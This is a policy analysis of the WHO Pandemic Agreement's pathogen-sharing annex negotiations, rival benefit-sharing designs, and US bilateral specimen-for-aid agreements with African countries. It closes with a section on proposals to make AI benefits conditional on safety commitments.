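The Africa Group and the Group for Equity, an alliance of 33 countries from several regions, lead the campaign for mandatory benefits. They want companies to accept binding contracts before receiving pathogens or data, and they want to trace who uses them. In December 2025 more than 80 countries submitted drafts of such contracts. The two groups also want licences and technology so that their countries can make vaccines themselves. The influenza contracts have mostly failed to provide these. The groups also want manufacturers to pay a subscription (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*).

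The EU and other high-income countries want to keep sequence data open and give companies reasons to invest in new products. They object to contracts that would apply in full from the earliest stage of research, regardless of who the user is or whether a product results. Buder reports that they worry such contracts would slow research, burden small companies and lead some users to avoid the system.

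The EU also accepts binding contracts, but in an early list of its ideas, published by the EEAS, it wanted them to be "both legally-binding and voluntarily concluded". A company could choose whether to sign, but would have to deliver if it did. But a company that can get the sequence elsewhere may have little reason to sign. In its *Analysis of the European Union Proposal on the Pandemic Agreement Annex* (2025), the South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, warned delegations about "structural gaps" in a later EU proposal.

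Both sides have a reasonable concern about public health. One side worries that the terms will discourage companies from developing a vaccine, which would leave nothing to share, and the other worries that if the terms are too weak, a vaccine may reach poorer countries too late.

The Group for Equity includes China, India and Brazil, which have their own vaccine industries, so the division is also not simply between countries with and without vaccine factories. Companies in these three countries could gain from technology transfer but might owe the WHO a fifth of their production.

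### Is ideology the problem?

Americo Zampetti, the EU's chief negotiator, told members of the European Parliament in September 2026 that the annex was "ideologically driven" and was keeping the whole treaty "hostage".

Some of the record supports him. Delegations spent late 2025 restoring their own wording instead of looking for compromises. Both sides also defend principles, with one stressing national control over pathogens and the other open data. Pakistan, speaking for countries in the eastern Mediterranean region, rejected the argument that companies can often find a sequence somewhere anyway, saying that finding data is different from having lawful, traceable access under agreed rules.

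But Zampetti also criticised developing countries for a "transactional approach", which does not fit well with the charge of ideology. If they see virus sharing as a transaction, negotiators can bargain over the terms. Both sides' positions also largely match their material interests. Countries with strong pharmaceutical industries want flexible duties for companies, and countries that expect to be short of vaccine want firm ones. Zampetti represents one side of the dispute and did not show that the other was more ideological than his own.

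### Broken trust

Developing countries more often describe the problem as a lack of trust. Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026) reports that Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group and three other countries at the November session, said a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience" would not earn the trust of pathogen providers. Indonesia, speaking for the Group for Equity, said no country wanted its response to depend on charity. Supari gave the same reason for turning down the WHO's offer of vaccine in 2007.

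This distrust has a practical basis. Suerie Moon, writing in the collection by Morich and colleagues, points out that countries will probably start sharing pathogens before they receive any products or payments. The 20 percent promise applies only in a pandemic emergency, so a country could share viruses for decades without receiving a dose under it. Even if both sets of rules start on the same day under Article 12, a vaccine would not be available that soon.

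Moon suggests that governments put money into the system from the beginning. In an example with a budget of $100 million a year, divided in proportion to national income, high-income countries would pay $64.7 million and low-income countries $0.4 million. The money could pay for laboratories and technology transfer before a pandemic. If distrust is the main obstacle, early payments should make agreement easier, because countries would not have to wait for an emergency to see whether others kept their word.

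Distrust helps explain why developing countries insist on contracts before access, but it does not fully explain why the talks have taken so long, since people who distrust each other often sign contracts. The two sides also disagree about how much the contracts should demand and which users should be required to sign them. More trust would not remove the cost to a company of giving up a fifth of its output.

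### Costs and incentives

A third explanation is that the treaty would require governments to act against their own interests. Developing countries would have to spend money on surveillance, laboratories and sequencing soon after joining, while vaccines might come much later or never. The WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that preparing the world for pandemics would cost more than $31 billion a year. Poorer governments also have to deal with diseases that are killing people now, such as malaria, which kills more than 600,000 people a year, and tuberculosis, which kills more than a million.

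The negotiations partly support this explanation. GHTC reports that low- and middle-income countries asked for money to carry out their new duties and that the final text did not fully address the request. But the $31 billion figure overstates the cost of the treaty, because countries would need to spend much of that money on pandemic preparation even without the treaty.

Governments approved the articles on surveillance in April 2025 and have since argued mainly about data, contracts and benefits. This also suggests that the cost of surveillance is not the main obstacle. Developing countries may have found the surveillance duties easier to accept because the text makes allowance for limited resources and because none of it binds them until there is an annex.

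The incentives of countries with vaccine factories are harder to overcome. As with the influenza contracts, their governments could keep doses at home in a pandemic, whatever a company has promised the WHO. The treaty says emergency trade measures should be targeted and temporary, but it does not ban export restrictions. It requires the annex to "facilitate the manufacture and export" of products but does not yet say how. Developing countries distrust the promise partly because they can see why a government might break it, so distrust and incentives overlap as explanations.

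Poor incentives make agreement difficult but not impossible. Governments faced similar incentives when they negotiated the PIP Framework and still reached a deal, although they could build on the yearly market for seasonal flu vaccine.

The progress reported in November 2026 also suggests that governments can still change their positions, although Tedros had warned in the spring that more time would not alter them. Since then, the Assembly has made binding contracts a required part of the outcome, which in principle meets one of developing countries' main demands. Governments still have to agree on what those contracts will say and who must sign them before receiving a pathogen.

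## Three rival designs for tying access to benefits

In July 2026 the Africa Group and the EU each presented a design for the PABS system. Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), an organisation that campaigns for access to medicines, proposed a third, in which a company would owe vaccine to the WHO even if it had never used the system.

An invented outbreak shows how the designs differ. Zambia's national laboratory finds a new coronavirus in several patients with severe pneumonia. A Danish company wants to make a vaccine. Within weeks a traveller carries the virus to a country that has not joined the Pandemic Agreement, where a laboratory posts the sequence in an open database. The WHO declares an international health emergency and, three months later, a pandemic emergency. The company eventually makes 300 million doses in a year. If it owes the full 20 percent that Article 12 aims for, it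 will donate 30 million doses to the WHO and reserve 30 million more at an affordable price.

Buder notes that the African and European designs both rely on a laboratory network coordinated by the WHO and give each sample a permanent identifier, which also stays with any sequence made from it. Under either design, Zambia could send its sample to a better-equipped laboratory once that laboratory had accepted binding terms on safety and use. The designs differ on who holds the sequence and when the company has to promise vaccine.

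### The Africa Group's federated model

Under the federated model, Zambia would keep the sequence, preferably in a national database. The WHO would run a hub connecting national and regional databases. The Danish company would register once with the hub, search its catalogue and send a request, which the hub would forward to Zambia's database.

The company's scientists would then analyse the sequence through the hub without moving it out of the database. They could download the raw sequence only if Zambia allowed it (Shashikant and Ramakrishnan, 2026, *Working group considers conceptual design of PABS system*).

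Before getting access, the company would have to accept a data access agreement with Zambia or a regional database and sign a contract with the WHO. According to Health Policy Watch, the contract would commit it to donating 10 percent of its products and supplying another 10 percent at cost. "At cost" is stricter than the treaty's "affordable prices", which could include a profit. The company would sign before knowing whether it could produce a working vaccine, but it would owe only a share of what it produced, so it would owe no doses if the vaccine failed.

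Article 12 requires the 20 percent only in a pandemic emergency, but some developing countries want benefits earlier. One delegate told Ramakrishnan that they could not accept having to share pathogens while developed countries refused to share benefits in the early stages of an outbreak. In the example, Zambia might already need tests and drugs during the three months before the pandemic emergency.

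The company could avoid the contract by taking the sequence from the open database abroad. The Africa Group wants to close such routes by having all pathogens and sequences flow "exclusively" through the WHO system, according to Health Policy Watch's *African Countries Affirm Support for Multilateral Pandemic Agreement*. *Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Algeria criticised designs in July that leave "parallel channels" open. But the treaty cannot bind a country that has not joined it.

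Zambia would also have trouble keeping the sequence to itself once the company started work. Some vaccines contain genetic instructions for making one of the virus's proteins. To design such a vaccine, the company would need to take a copy of at least that part of the sequence.

The EU and others object that this kind of system could slow research. The Africa Group replies that a European project, the Genomic Data Infrastructure, runs a similar system across 22 countries and can answer queries in "about 5 to 30 minutes". This is a good answer to worries about computing time, but signing a contract can take much longer. The WHO introduced the Shipment Notice for influenza because of delays over signatures. Large manufacturers could sign standard contracts before an outbreak, but a university or small company that became interested only after the virus appeared would still have to accept the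 terms before it could start.

Scientists also combine sequences with other information, such as patient records, protein structures and wastewater samples. Love (2026), KEI's director, argues in the briefing *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that combining data this way is harder when conditions follow the data from one user to the next. The Africa Group designed its hub to let researchers run one analysis across many databases, but this would help only with data inside the system.

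Each country would also need a reliable database and staff to run it. If Zambia's database failed during the outbreak, researchers could lose access to the sequence. An African delegate told Shashikant and Ramakrishnan that the present system favours countries with laboratories and computing capacity, and the Africa Group wants money to build both. Until that money arrived, the model would probably work worst in the countries it is supposed to help.

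The drug industry doubts that such a system would improve access to medicines. Health Policy Watch's *Africa Asserts Itself as WHO Pandemic Agreement Talks Resume* reports that the industry group IFPMA told the July meeting that the main bottlenecks had been financing, regulation and delivery, not supply. That claim does not fit the first year of COVID-19 vaccination, when high-income countries bought most of the early doses.

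### The EU's hybrid model

The EU's hybrid model builds on the several ways scientists already share sequences. Zambia could use any database the WHO recognised, and could also share the virus outside the PABS system. Some recognised databases would require users to register, while others would only require them to click to accept terms and would not record who they were.

Samples and sequences could each travel by three routes, which the EU labels with traffic-light colours:

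- on the green route, the company accepts basic terms of use but promises no benefits
- on the orange route, it also commits to signing a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO later
- on the red route, it signs that contract before getting access

Duties would also vary with the type of user and emergency, so a university would probably owe less than a manufacturer. If Zambia insisted on the red route, the Danish company would owe about as much as under the federated model. On the green route, the company would owe nothing unless it later chose to sign. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan, who write for Third World Network and criticize the hybrid model, say the EU prefers the green route.

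The orange route resembles a 2014 EU regulation. In an international health emergency, that regulation lets users obtain a pathogen before they sign a benefit-sharing agreement, as long as they sign one within a set period. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan point out that the hybrid model sets no deadline and no consequence for a company that never signs. Negotiators could add both.

Adeel Mumtaz Khokhar, a Pakistani negotiator, said developing countries were prepared to explore a similar design, with a basic contract for access followed by a full contract if the recipient developed a product (Cullinan 2026, *Developed Countries Propose ‘Hybrid’ Model Ahead of Pandemic Agreement Talks*).

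The two sides are closer on physical samples than their models suggest. According to WHO's *Pre-IGWG7 informals outcomes* (2026), governments largely agreed by July that anyone outside the laboratory network should accept a shipment agreement before receiving a sample. They still disagreed about whether this agreement should only give notice of a later contract, commit the recipient to signing one, or include the benefits from the start.

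Sequences are harder to control. Even if Zambia chose the red route, another member country with a patient could choose the green one. The company could then use that country's sequence instead, and Zambia's strict terms would bind nobody. If users could download sequences anonymously, the WHO might have to track down thousands of people to find out who owed benefits. A company could also work with a university that had declared itself a non-commercial user. Negotiators have discussed this problem but not solved it.

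When developed countries first presented the hybrid idea in spring 2026, Khokhar called it "essentially the status quo" because it let countries keep sharing pathogens however they wanted. Munoz Tellez and Syam (2026), in *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System*, argue that the annex cannot oblige countries to share pathogens while leaving users free to decide whether to join. This is a reasonable reading of the treaty's promise to put access and benefits "on an equal footing". But the federated model would not stop a company from using a sequence published outside the system either. The hybrid model makes it easier to avoid sharing benefits because some routes within the system do not require it.

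Supporters reply that a system people use may bring in more benefits than a strict one they avoid. Alexandra Finch, who works for the Panel for a Global Public Health Convention, thinks the hybrid model best reflects how scientists share data. She would add enforceable duties and permanent identifiers for tracing how people use the data, though an identifier that shows which laboratory produced a sequence can't show who copied it anonymously.

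Research funding could give users another reason to sign. Taime Sylvester, a Namibian negotiator, suggested that governments and foundations could require the researchers they fund to follow the PABS rules. The EU's research programme already requires compliance with the Nagoya Protocol. Such a condition could influence universities and small companies that depend on grants, but a large manufacturer that pays for its own research could still refuse to sign.

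### KEI's proposal to separate access from benefits

KEI's proposed 160-word annex would make a company's duty to share depend on selling a vaccine rather than on how it got the virus. KEI's *De-linking equitable sharing of Pandemic production obligations from access to PABS materials* (2026) explains that governments that joined the treaty would require any manufacturer seeking to register or sell a pandemic product to have a binding agreement with the WHO on sharing it.

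Zambia could publish the sequence freely or attach conditions to it, and the Danish company could use any copy it found. When the company applied to sell its vaccine in a member country, it would have to show its contract with the WHO. That country's government would not have to negotiate the contract or enforce its terms.

The source of the sequence would therefore matter much less. The table shows how many of the company's 300 million doses the WHO could claim in a pandemic emergency if the company owed the full 20 percent. The figure for KEI's proposal depends on the company wanting to sell in member countries and on those countries enforcing the rule.

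| Source of the sequence | Federated model | Hybrid model | KEI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zambia, through the PABS system | 60 million | 60 million on the red route, possibly none on the green | 60 million |
| Open database in a non-member country | None | None | 60 million |

Love expects AI to make duties that depend on where a company got a sequence even harder to enforce. Companies design drugs and vaccines with AI models trained on millions of sequences, and usually nobody can show that any one sequence led to a product. A vaccine against the new coronavirus would have an obvious link to the virus, but the WHO would still struggle to prove whether the company had used the sequence from Zambia's database or the open one, because the two copies would be nearly identical.

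KEI limits the duty to share to products for the pathogen in question. If an existing arthritis drug also helped coronavirus patients, its maker would not have to share doses sold for arthritis. KEI has also drafted a more flexible rule for international emergencies that are not pandemic emergencies. A manufacturer would still need a WHO contract to sell its product, but it would negotiate the quantities and prices with WHO. The contract could also include licences and manufacturing know-how.

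The main difficulty is that the proposal depends on governments with large markets to enforce it. Love says it has met opposition from countries that do not want to enforce such a rule or do not believe others would. If a vaccine's maker had not signed with the WHO, European regulators might have to reject the vaccine during a pandemic, while their own people were waiting for it. Few companies would believe that threat. A government could make the rule more credible by insisting on the contract before the vaccine was ready and the public was demanding it.

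Love accepts that governments could ignore their obligations but replies that this is true of any PABS system. A company can often get a virus elsewhere but cannot easily replace a large national market. International donors could add pressure by buying only from companies that had signed. This is a strong argument for KEI's proposal over the other two designs, although it does not solve the problem of export bans.

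The proposal would also shift leverage from countries that supply samples to countries with large markets. Zambia controls its first samples, but a vaccine company needs the European market far more than the Zambian one. Countries that waited for COVID-19 vaccines may not want to rely on European regulators to enforce their claim.

They might not have to give up their own leverage, because Love says the proposal would allow access contracts to continue. Negotiators could combine the proposal with the federated or hybrid model. A company that got around the access rules would then still need a contract to sell its vaccine.

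### Whether fair access should depend on a trade

KEI would still require companies to hand over a share of their products. Other critics think access and benefit-sharing is the wrong way to pursue fairness. A trade turns countries and companies into sellers and buyers who each try to get the most for themselves, although all would gain from stopping the outbreak. It also implies that people are entitled to vaccine because their country supplied a virus, when people in a country with no laboratory to find the virus may need the vaccine just as much.

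The WHO's rules for distributing vaccine take this into account, but that weakens the trade of samples for benefits. If the WHO rewarded countries for sharing, it would favour those with good laboratories, which tend to be richer. Under its rules, Zambia in the example would instead receive doses according to risk and need, whether or not it had shared its virus promptly. A single country therefore has little to gain from sharing one more sample. Developing countries can still gain by bargaining together over the rules, as they did after Indonesia stopped sharing H5N1.

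These critics would instead create a permanent successor to COVAX that would order vaccines in advance for poorer countries and distribute them by need. Governments could pay for it with a charge on the pharmaceutical industry. They would set it up before asking for freer sharing of pathogens, so that no country would have to hold back a virus to protect its access to vaccines.

Many developing countries distrust proposals to give up the trade of access for benefits. Caribbean countries told the July meeting that pathogens and sequences had been shared on time during COVID-19, yet small island states were at the back of the queue because they had little purchasing power. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Pakistan, speaking for the eastern Mediterranean region, rejected voluntary contributions or goodwill as a substitute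 for the link between access and benefits. Indonesia said there was "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to".

The critics argue persuasively that vaccine should go to countries by need rather than by the luck of having found a virus. They are less clear about how poorer countries would secure it. COVAX was also supposed to serve countries by need, but richer governments bought doses ahead of it. Creating the new body first would reduce the risk for poorer countries, but richer ones would have to agree to fund it and let it buy early doses that their own populations wanted.

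### Paying before an outbreak

Suerie Moon's proposal for early government funding, in the collection by Morich and colleagues, would give developing countries some benefits before an emergency, but it would not settle who owes vaccine. The table starts with Moon's example of $100 million a year, divided in proportion to national income. She also suggests that governments could ask only high-income and upper-middle-income countries to pay. The last column divides the same total between those two groups, again in proportion to national income.

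| Country group | If all groups pay | If only the two richer groups pay |
|---|---:|---:|
| High income | $64.7 million | $70.2 million |
| Upper middle income | $27.5 million | $29.8 million |
| Lower middle income | $7.1 million | $0 |
| Low income | $0.4 million | $0 |

Exempting the poorer groups from contributing would cost high-income countries only about $5.5 million more a year. Moon sees an advantage in having every country contribute, because the fund would then look less like charity. The poorest countries would pay little compared with what they could receive.

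Companies could pay too. Moon suggests a yearly subscription for unlimited access to pathogens and data, or separate fees for particular materials. Companies could also owe royalties if a product sold well. But access fees have the same weakness as access contracts, because a company that finds the sequence in an open database has less reason to pay. Charging small companies that depend on public grants would also mostly move public money from one budget to another.

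Moon therefore thinks governments have to provide the initial funding, and wants the annex to make their payments mandatory. The High Seas Treaty offers a precedent, since each developed member must pay an extra 50% every year on top of its assessed contribution to the treaty's budget.

Most major donors have recently cut health aid, so this is a bad time to ask for more. Moon proposes taking the money from defence or general health budgets and treating it as an insurance premium. That might make the payments easier to defend at home, but a government looking for savings could still fall behind on them.

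The sums are too small to replace a share of production. At an assumed price of $5 a dose, $100 million would buy 20 million doses, fewer than the 30 million the Danish company would have to donate. The money could do more good before an outbreak. It could fund the databases that the federated model requires, or pay a company to teach manufacturers in developing countries to make its products. It could also give Zambia a better laboratory before its first patients fell ill, which might help it find the virus sooner.

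## How bilateral deals compete with a common bargain

While governments in Geneva negotiated the annex, the United States began seeking its own access to pathogens. It has no part in the annex talks because it left the WHO. President Trump started the withdrawal on taking office in January 2025, and it took formal effect a year later. Since December 2025 the United States has offered health aid to one country at a time and asked many of them for pathogen samples and health data in return.

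### The size of the programme

In early 2025 the Trump administration dismantled USAID, the agency that had run much of America's foreign aid. That September it published the America First Global Health Strategy, under which each recipient of health aid signs its own agreement with Washington. According to KFF's *America First MOU Bilateral Global Health Agreements* (2026), the agreements set out plans for 2026 to 2030 in which American aid falls and the recipient promises to spend more of its own money on health.

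By October 8, 2026, the State Department had signed 36 of these agreements. It values them at more than $27.2 billion in a press release carried by allAfrica, *U.S. and Zambia Sign Global Health Partnership* (2026). American money accounts for $16.1 billion of that, and recipients are supposed to provide the other $11.1 billion. KFF cautions that it is not always clear whether such pledges are new spending or include what governments already spend.

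The promise to share pathogens is in a separate specimen agreement, which far fewer countries are known to have signed. *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals*, by the American consumer group Public Citizen, counts at least eleven signatories, all in Africa. The State Department has published nine of the agreements and reported two more to Congress without releasing the texts.

### What a country gives and gets

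The U.S. Government's *Model Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025), a template marked as not for public disclosure, covers new diseases that could cause an epidemic or pandemic. When the United States asks for a specimen, the partner country must start sharing it within five days, unless the two governments agree on another timetable. The United States may then pass the specimen to up to ten American companies or institutions to develop tests, drugs and vaccines. The template does not require these recipients to promise anything to the partner country or the WHO.

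In return, if someone develops a product "primarily" from the country's specimens, the United States will rank the country's request for it "immediately behind" US domestic need, subject to available funds and American law. It will also make "best efforts" to offer the product for no more than the US government pays.

Suppose an American company makes 300 million doses of a one-dose vaccine in the first year of a pandemic. The United States has about 340 million people, so it could claim every dose before the country that supplied the virus received any. Under the target in the Pandemic Agreement, the WHO would get 60 million. Being second in line after the United States would matter less for a disease like Ebola, which rarely reaches that country. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the 2026 Ebola outbreak began, is one of the eleven countries.

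The word "primarily" could weaken the promise further. Public Citizen points out that vaccines often combine material from several samples, so the United States could argue that no single country's specimen was the main one.

The Star's *US seeks pathogen data in exchange for foreign health aid, document shows* (2025) reported that countries would have to share pathogens for 25 years, although the aid runs only until 2030. The template puts the 25 years in brackets, which leaves the number open to negotiation. It also lets either side leave on a year's notice, but only once the aid agreement has ended, so a country that wants to keep its aid can't use this exit. A country whose aid stopped at the end of 2030 could be out by early 2032, though the United States could keep using any specimens it already had.

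The two governments also have different means of enforcing the agreement. The United States can change or end its aid if the country fails to share, but the country can only ask for consultations if the United States fails to provide a vaccine.

Some governments negotiated better terms than the template. Public Citizen compared seven signed agreements with it and found that Nigeria, Uganda and Mozambique had won the right to know when the United States passes their specimens to others, and to redirect some of their aid to buy the resulting products. Nigeria and Uganda also secured acknowledgement in publications, the lack of which Indonesia had complained about in 2007. But all three countries removed the limit of ten recipients, which could let the United States pass their specimens to more companies. None of the seven governments obtained a guaranteed share of production.

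### The American case and its critics

In December 2025 the U.S. State Department (2025) said that the agreements were making America "safer, stronger, and more prosperous" and helping recipients "stand on their own". At the signing in Lusaka, the American chargé d'affaires, Mich Coker, said that helping Zambia detect outbreaks quickly meant "we are protecting Americans as well as Zambians".

There is a reasonable case for this approach. The agreements pay for laboratories, health workers and medicines now, whereas the 20 percent promised in the Pandemic Agreement would arrive only in a pandemic emergency. Suerie Moon recommended early benefits for the PABS system as well. The specimen agreements also contain a clear duty to send samples quickly, which the PIP Framework does not. The U.S. State Department's *Lesotho Health Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025) took effect 30 days after signature,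 while the annex talks were continuing.

Critics say that governments had little choice. Human Rights Watch's *Global Health Aid Tied to Harmful Conditions* (2026) examines agreements with seven African countries and reports that earlier American cuts had cost them more than $800 million in health aid. Washington then offered money on new conditions to governments already short of it. According to the group's full assessment, in allAfrica's *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* (2026), breaking one of the data conditions could lose a government between $124 million in aid over five years, for Liberia, and $1.8 billion, for Nigeria.

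Whether the aid counts as a benefit depends on the comparison. A country that signs gains a great deal compared with getting no aid, but it may be getting less money than it did before 2025 and giving specimens as well. In 2007, Indonesia also put conditions on something others had come to rely on, its virus samples. But patients depend on HIV treatment every day, while a vaccine manufacturer can often wait or look for another sample.

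### Four countries' responses

| Country | Response | Specimen sharing | American health aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | Left the talks in February 2026 | None agreed | Ended in September 2026 |
| Ghana | Refused in April 2026 | None agreed | Turned down $109 million |
| Kenya | Signed in December 2025, then faced court cases | No specimen agreement | About $1.6 billion over five years |
| Zambia | Signed in October 2026 | Clauses removed, according to its government | $1.52 billion over five years |

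Zimbabwe rejected the basic exchange in a proposed $300 million health deal with the United States. Its spokesman, Nick Mangwana, said the country would provide "the raw materials for scientific discovery" with no assurance that its people could get the products, as the Associated Press reported in Zimba (2026), *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal without patient data*. Seven months after Zimbabwe walked away, the United States announced that it had ended all health assistance to the country.

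Local media reported that Namibia also rejected some of the clauses. In September the United States said it would phase out funding for Namibia's HIV programme, but neither government publicly connected the two events.

In Ghana the dispute was mostly about patient data. You, Gao and Xu (2026) report in *U.S. health aid meets resistance across Africa* that the United States wanted 25 years of health records, and that ten American entities could have used the data without further approval from Ghana. They write for Xinhua, China's state news agency, which has an interest in stressing resistance to the United States, but the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, also says that Ghana and Zimbabwe withdrew over data and specimens. Ghana had much less American money at stake than Kenya or Zambia, which may have made it easier to refuse.

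Kenya signed the first of the bilateral health agreements with the United States on December 4, 2025. According to Devex's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal*, the Kenyan government said it had not signed a specimen agreement. It said it would share data on request if its regulators approved and the data concerned work the United States supported. A Kenyan health official said the two countries would test outbreak specimens jointly.

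Activists still challenged the agreement in court over privacy, public spending and Parliament's role in approving it. The High Court suspended the agreement on December 19. The Court of Appeal lifted the suspension in May 2026 and gave its reasons in October, according to allAfrica's *Court of Appeal Clears Kenya-U.S. Health Deal for Implementation Pending Appeal* (2026). The judges feared patients could die if treatment for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria stopped. They also worried that the money might go elsewhere before the case ended, leaving no agreement to rule on.

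The Court of Appeal did not decide whether the agreement is constitutional. The privacy case was still going on in late November, when the American envoy, Carla Benini, said the patient data was anonymised, according to The Rio Times' *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal* (2026). The next day, ABC News' *US-backed Ebola quarantine center violated constitution, Kenyan court rules* (2026) reported that the High Court had ruled against the government in a separate case about a quarantine facility, which left the health agreement in place.

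Dependence on aid can limit even a court. Kenya's judges could not easily pause the agreement to examine its terms, because a pause might have harmed patients.

### Why separate deals weaken a common front

A bilateral specimen agreement can give the United States another way to get a virus, which leaves it with less reason to accept the terms of the PABS system. In the 2007 talks with Baxter, by contrast, the supplier, Indonesia, hoped to gain from going around the WHO.

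Bilateral deals also make it harder for suppliers to hold out together. Suppose the same virus is spreading in five countries and a foreign buyer needs samples from only one. If all five insist on a common contract, each will get vaccine worth $100 million. The buyer offers $40 million in aid to any country that supplies samples without that contract. Once one accepts, the buyer has the virus, and the countries that refused get nothing.

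A government that turns down the aid gains only if the other four do the same. If it thinks that each of them is 75 percent likely to refuse and that they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is about 32 percent. Holding out is then worth $32 million on average, so the government does better by taking the $40 million. Every other government can reason the same way, and all five may settle for less than they could have won together. With ten countries, each government would have to be about 90 percent sure that each of the others would refuse before holding out made sense.

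Secrecy makes it harder for governments to trust one another. The State Department posted five of the main agreements in March 2026 and removed them days later, and Public Citizen has sued for the release of more. A health minister who cannot see what neighbouring countries have signed cannot easily judge whether they will hold out, or what terms to ask for. When Public Citizen compared nine of the main agreements with their template, it found large differences, often with no clear link to disease or national budgets.

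A country can sign with the United States and still join the PABS system, so the five-country example is too stark in one respect. South Centre's *The US Bilateral Specimen Sharing Agreement in the Proposed PEPFAR MOUs* (2025) acknowledges that the American terms do not explicitly stop countries from sharing samples with the WHO, but argues that they effectively give the United States priority. The template requires only that a country's participation in a multilateral system not interfere with its duties to the United States.

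This makes signing more tempting, since a country would keep its claim to vaccine from the WHO. It also means the PABS system could lose control of a virus without losing access to it. An American company could get the virus from its own government and owe the WHO nothing, while a Danish competitor that used the PABS system might owe a fifth of its production. The Danish company would then have good reason to ask for weaker terms. KEI's proposal would be less vulnerable to this problem because it would treat both companies alike in any member country's market.

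Health Policy Watch's *US Ties Global Health Aid to Data Sharing on Pathogens* warned that the bilateral deals could "potentially torpedo" the PABS system, but so far they have not. All the countries whose specimen agreements Public Citizen reviewed belong to the African bloc in the annex talks, and more than 80 percent of the bloc's members reportedly back the federated model. But some of these countries have already promised pathogens to the United States without the kind of contract they demand in Geneva.

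Public Citizen suggests that these countries could limit the damage by always sharing sequences through common databases instead of sending them to Washington. But under the template, this option applies only "if requested by the U.S. Government". Countries could more easily agree to request the same amendments, such as the right to know who receives their specimens.

### What Zambia's result shows

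Zambia rejected the American terms for health aid and still secured funding. Talks had stalled over data privacy and because the United States had tried to link the aid to critical minerals, according to Polity's *Zambia to sign $1.5bn US health pact after resolving differences over data-sharing* (2026). A leaked State Department memo said the United States would have to show that it was willing to "publicly take support away from Zambia on a massive scale". On October 8, 2026, the two governments signed an agreement worth $2.49 billion over five years, of which Zambia is to provide $975 million.

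Zambia's health minister, Roma Chilengi, said the country would share no specimens under its health financing pact with the United States "because we removed all those aspects that raised concerns" (Zimba 2026, *US, Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact*, Associated Press). Two days earlier, he had said that the clauses on individual health data were gone too. Public Citizen's *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements* lists only an unsigned draft for Zambia, so outsiders cannot yet check the final wording.

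Zambia got better terms than its neighbours, according to *Zambia agrees health deal with US after resolving dispute* (Motsoeneng, 2026), and copper is one possible reason. Zambia is Africa's second-largest copper producer, and the United States wanted access to its mines, so Washington had something to lose if relations broke down. But minerals do not guarantee good terms. Xinhua reports that Washington had also made demands over Zimbabwe's minerals, and Zimbabwe lost all its health aid.

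The United States may also have given up little by dropping the specimen clauses. Three of Zambia's neighbours, the DRC, Malawi and Mozambique, had already signed specimen agreements. A dangerous virus in Zambia could well spread to one of them, and the United States could then request it there. If so, Zambia's exemption would have been harder to win if the other countries had all refused to share too.

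The United States also seems willing to fund some countries besides Zambia without a promise of specimens. Kenya and Tanzania both signed health agreements but said they had not signed specimen agreements, and most of the 36 countries are not known to have signed one. Zimbabwe might have obtained similar terms if it had kept negotiating, although Zambia's success eight months later does not prove that those terms were available in February.

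It is unclear what Zambia gave in return. Chilengi denied that any draft he had seen mentioned minerals. Washington could still have wanted a minerals agreement signed alongside the health agreement, as reported, because the health text did not have to mention the link. The two governments are still to negotiate over minerals separately. If Zambia grants American companies better access to its copper than it otherwise would have, it may have given that access, rather than viruses, in return for the aid.

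## Proposals to make AI benefits conditional on safety commitments

Under the American agreements, a country that stops sharing pathogens can lose its health aid. Some researchers have proposed a similar arrangement for AI. Countries that accepted safety commitments would get AI systems, computing power or income from AI, and could lose these benefits if they broke the commitments. The offers would come mainly from the United States, China and the few other countries that make advanced chips or "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems.

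### What a country could receive

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) sorts the possible benefits into resources for building AI, the use of finished systems, and money. The resources include chips, data and training for engineers. Countries could use finished systems through ordinary apps or by connecting their own software to a model that runs on the provider's computers. The money could come from company profits or taxes. A summary of the report by Clare, Manning and Dennis also describes a fund that would buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to people around the world.

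A provider can take back some of these benefits much more easily than others:

| Benefit | How the provider could withdraw it | What the country would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Stop future payments | Payments already made |
| Use of a model on the provider's computers | Close the account | Work already done with the model |
| Chips in the country's own data centres | Refuse to sell newer ones | The old chips |
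| The model itself | No reliable way | The model |

When a country uses a model on the provider's computers, the provider can watch for misuse, slow the service down or offer only an older version. Sharing the model itself means handing over its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and the provider can never be sure of getting every copy back.

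Chips are harder to classify. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) points out that AI companies have to keep buying new chips to stay competitive, so a supplier that refuses the next order can hurt even a country with plenty of old chips. Engineers are also working on chips that would slow down or stop unless the supplier regularly renewed a digital permit.

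Suppose a country agrees to regulate its large data centres, and in return its hospitals get to use a foreign AI model. If the model runs on the provider's computers, the provider can shut off access the day the government drops the regulations. If the country has the model's weights, the provider loses that leverage because the hospitals can keep using the model. But having the weights also protects the hospitals if the provider breaks its promise.

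### The GovAI report

In a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, Dennis and colleagues identify three motives for sharing AI's benefits: helping poorer countries develop, letting more countries shape their own technology, and serving the foreign policy of the leading AI states. Making benefits conditional on safety commitments falls under the third motive.

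All countries may gain if everyone follows common safety standards, but each may be tempted to ignore them while others comply. A government with a young AI industry may also fear that the standards will hold it back. Limiting access to AI benefits to participating countries would give each more reason to join. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, suggests that shared resources could attract countries that are not at the forefront of AI.

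Dennis and colleagues also think benefit-sharing could make AI development less of a race. A country that trusted others to share the gains would lose less by coming second, so it might take fewer risks to come first.

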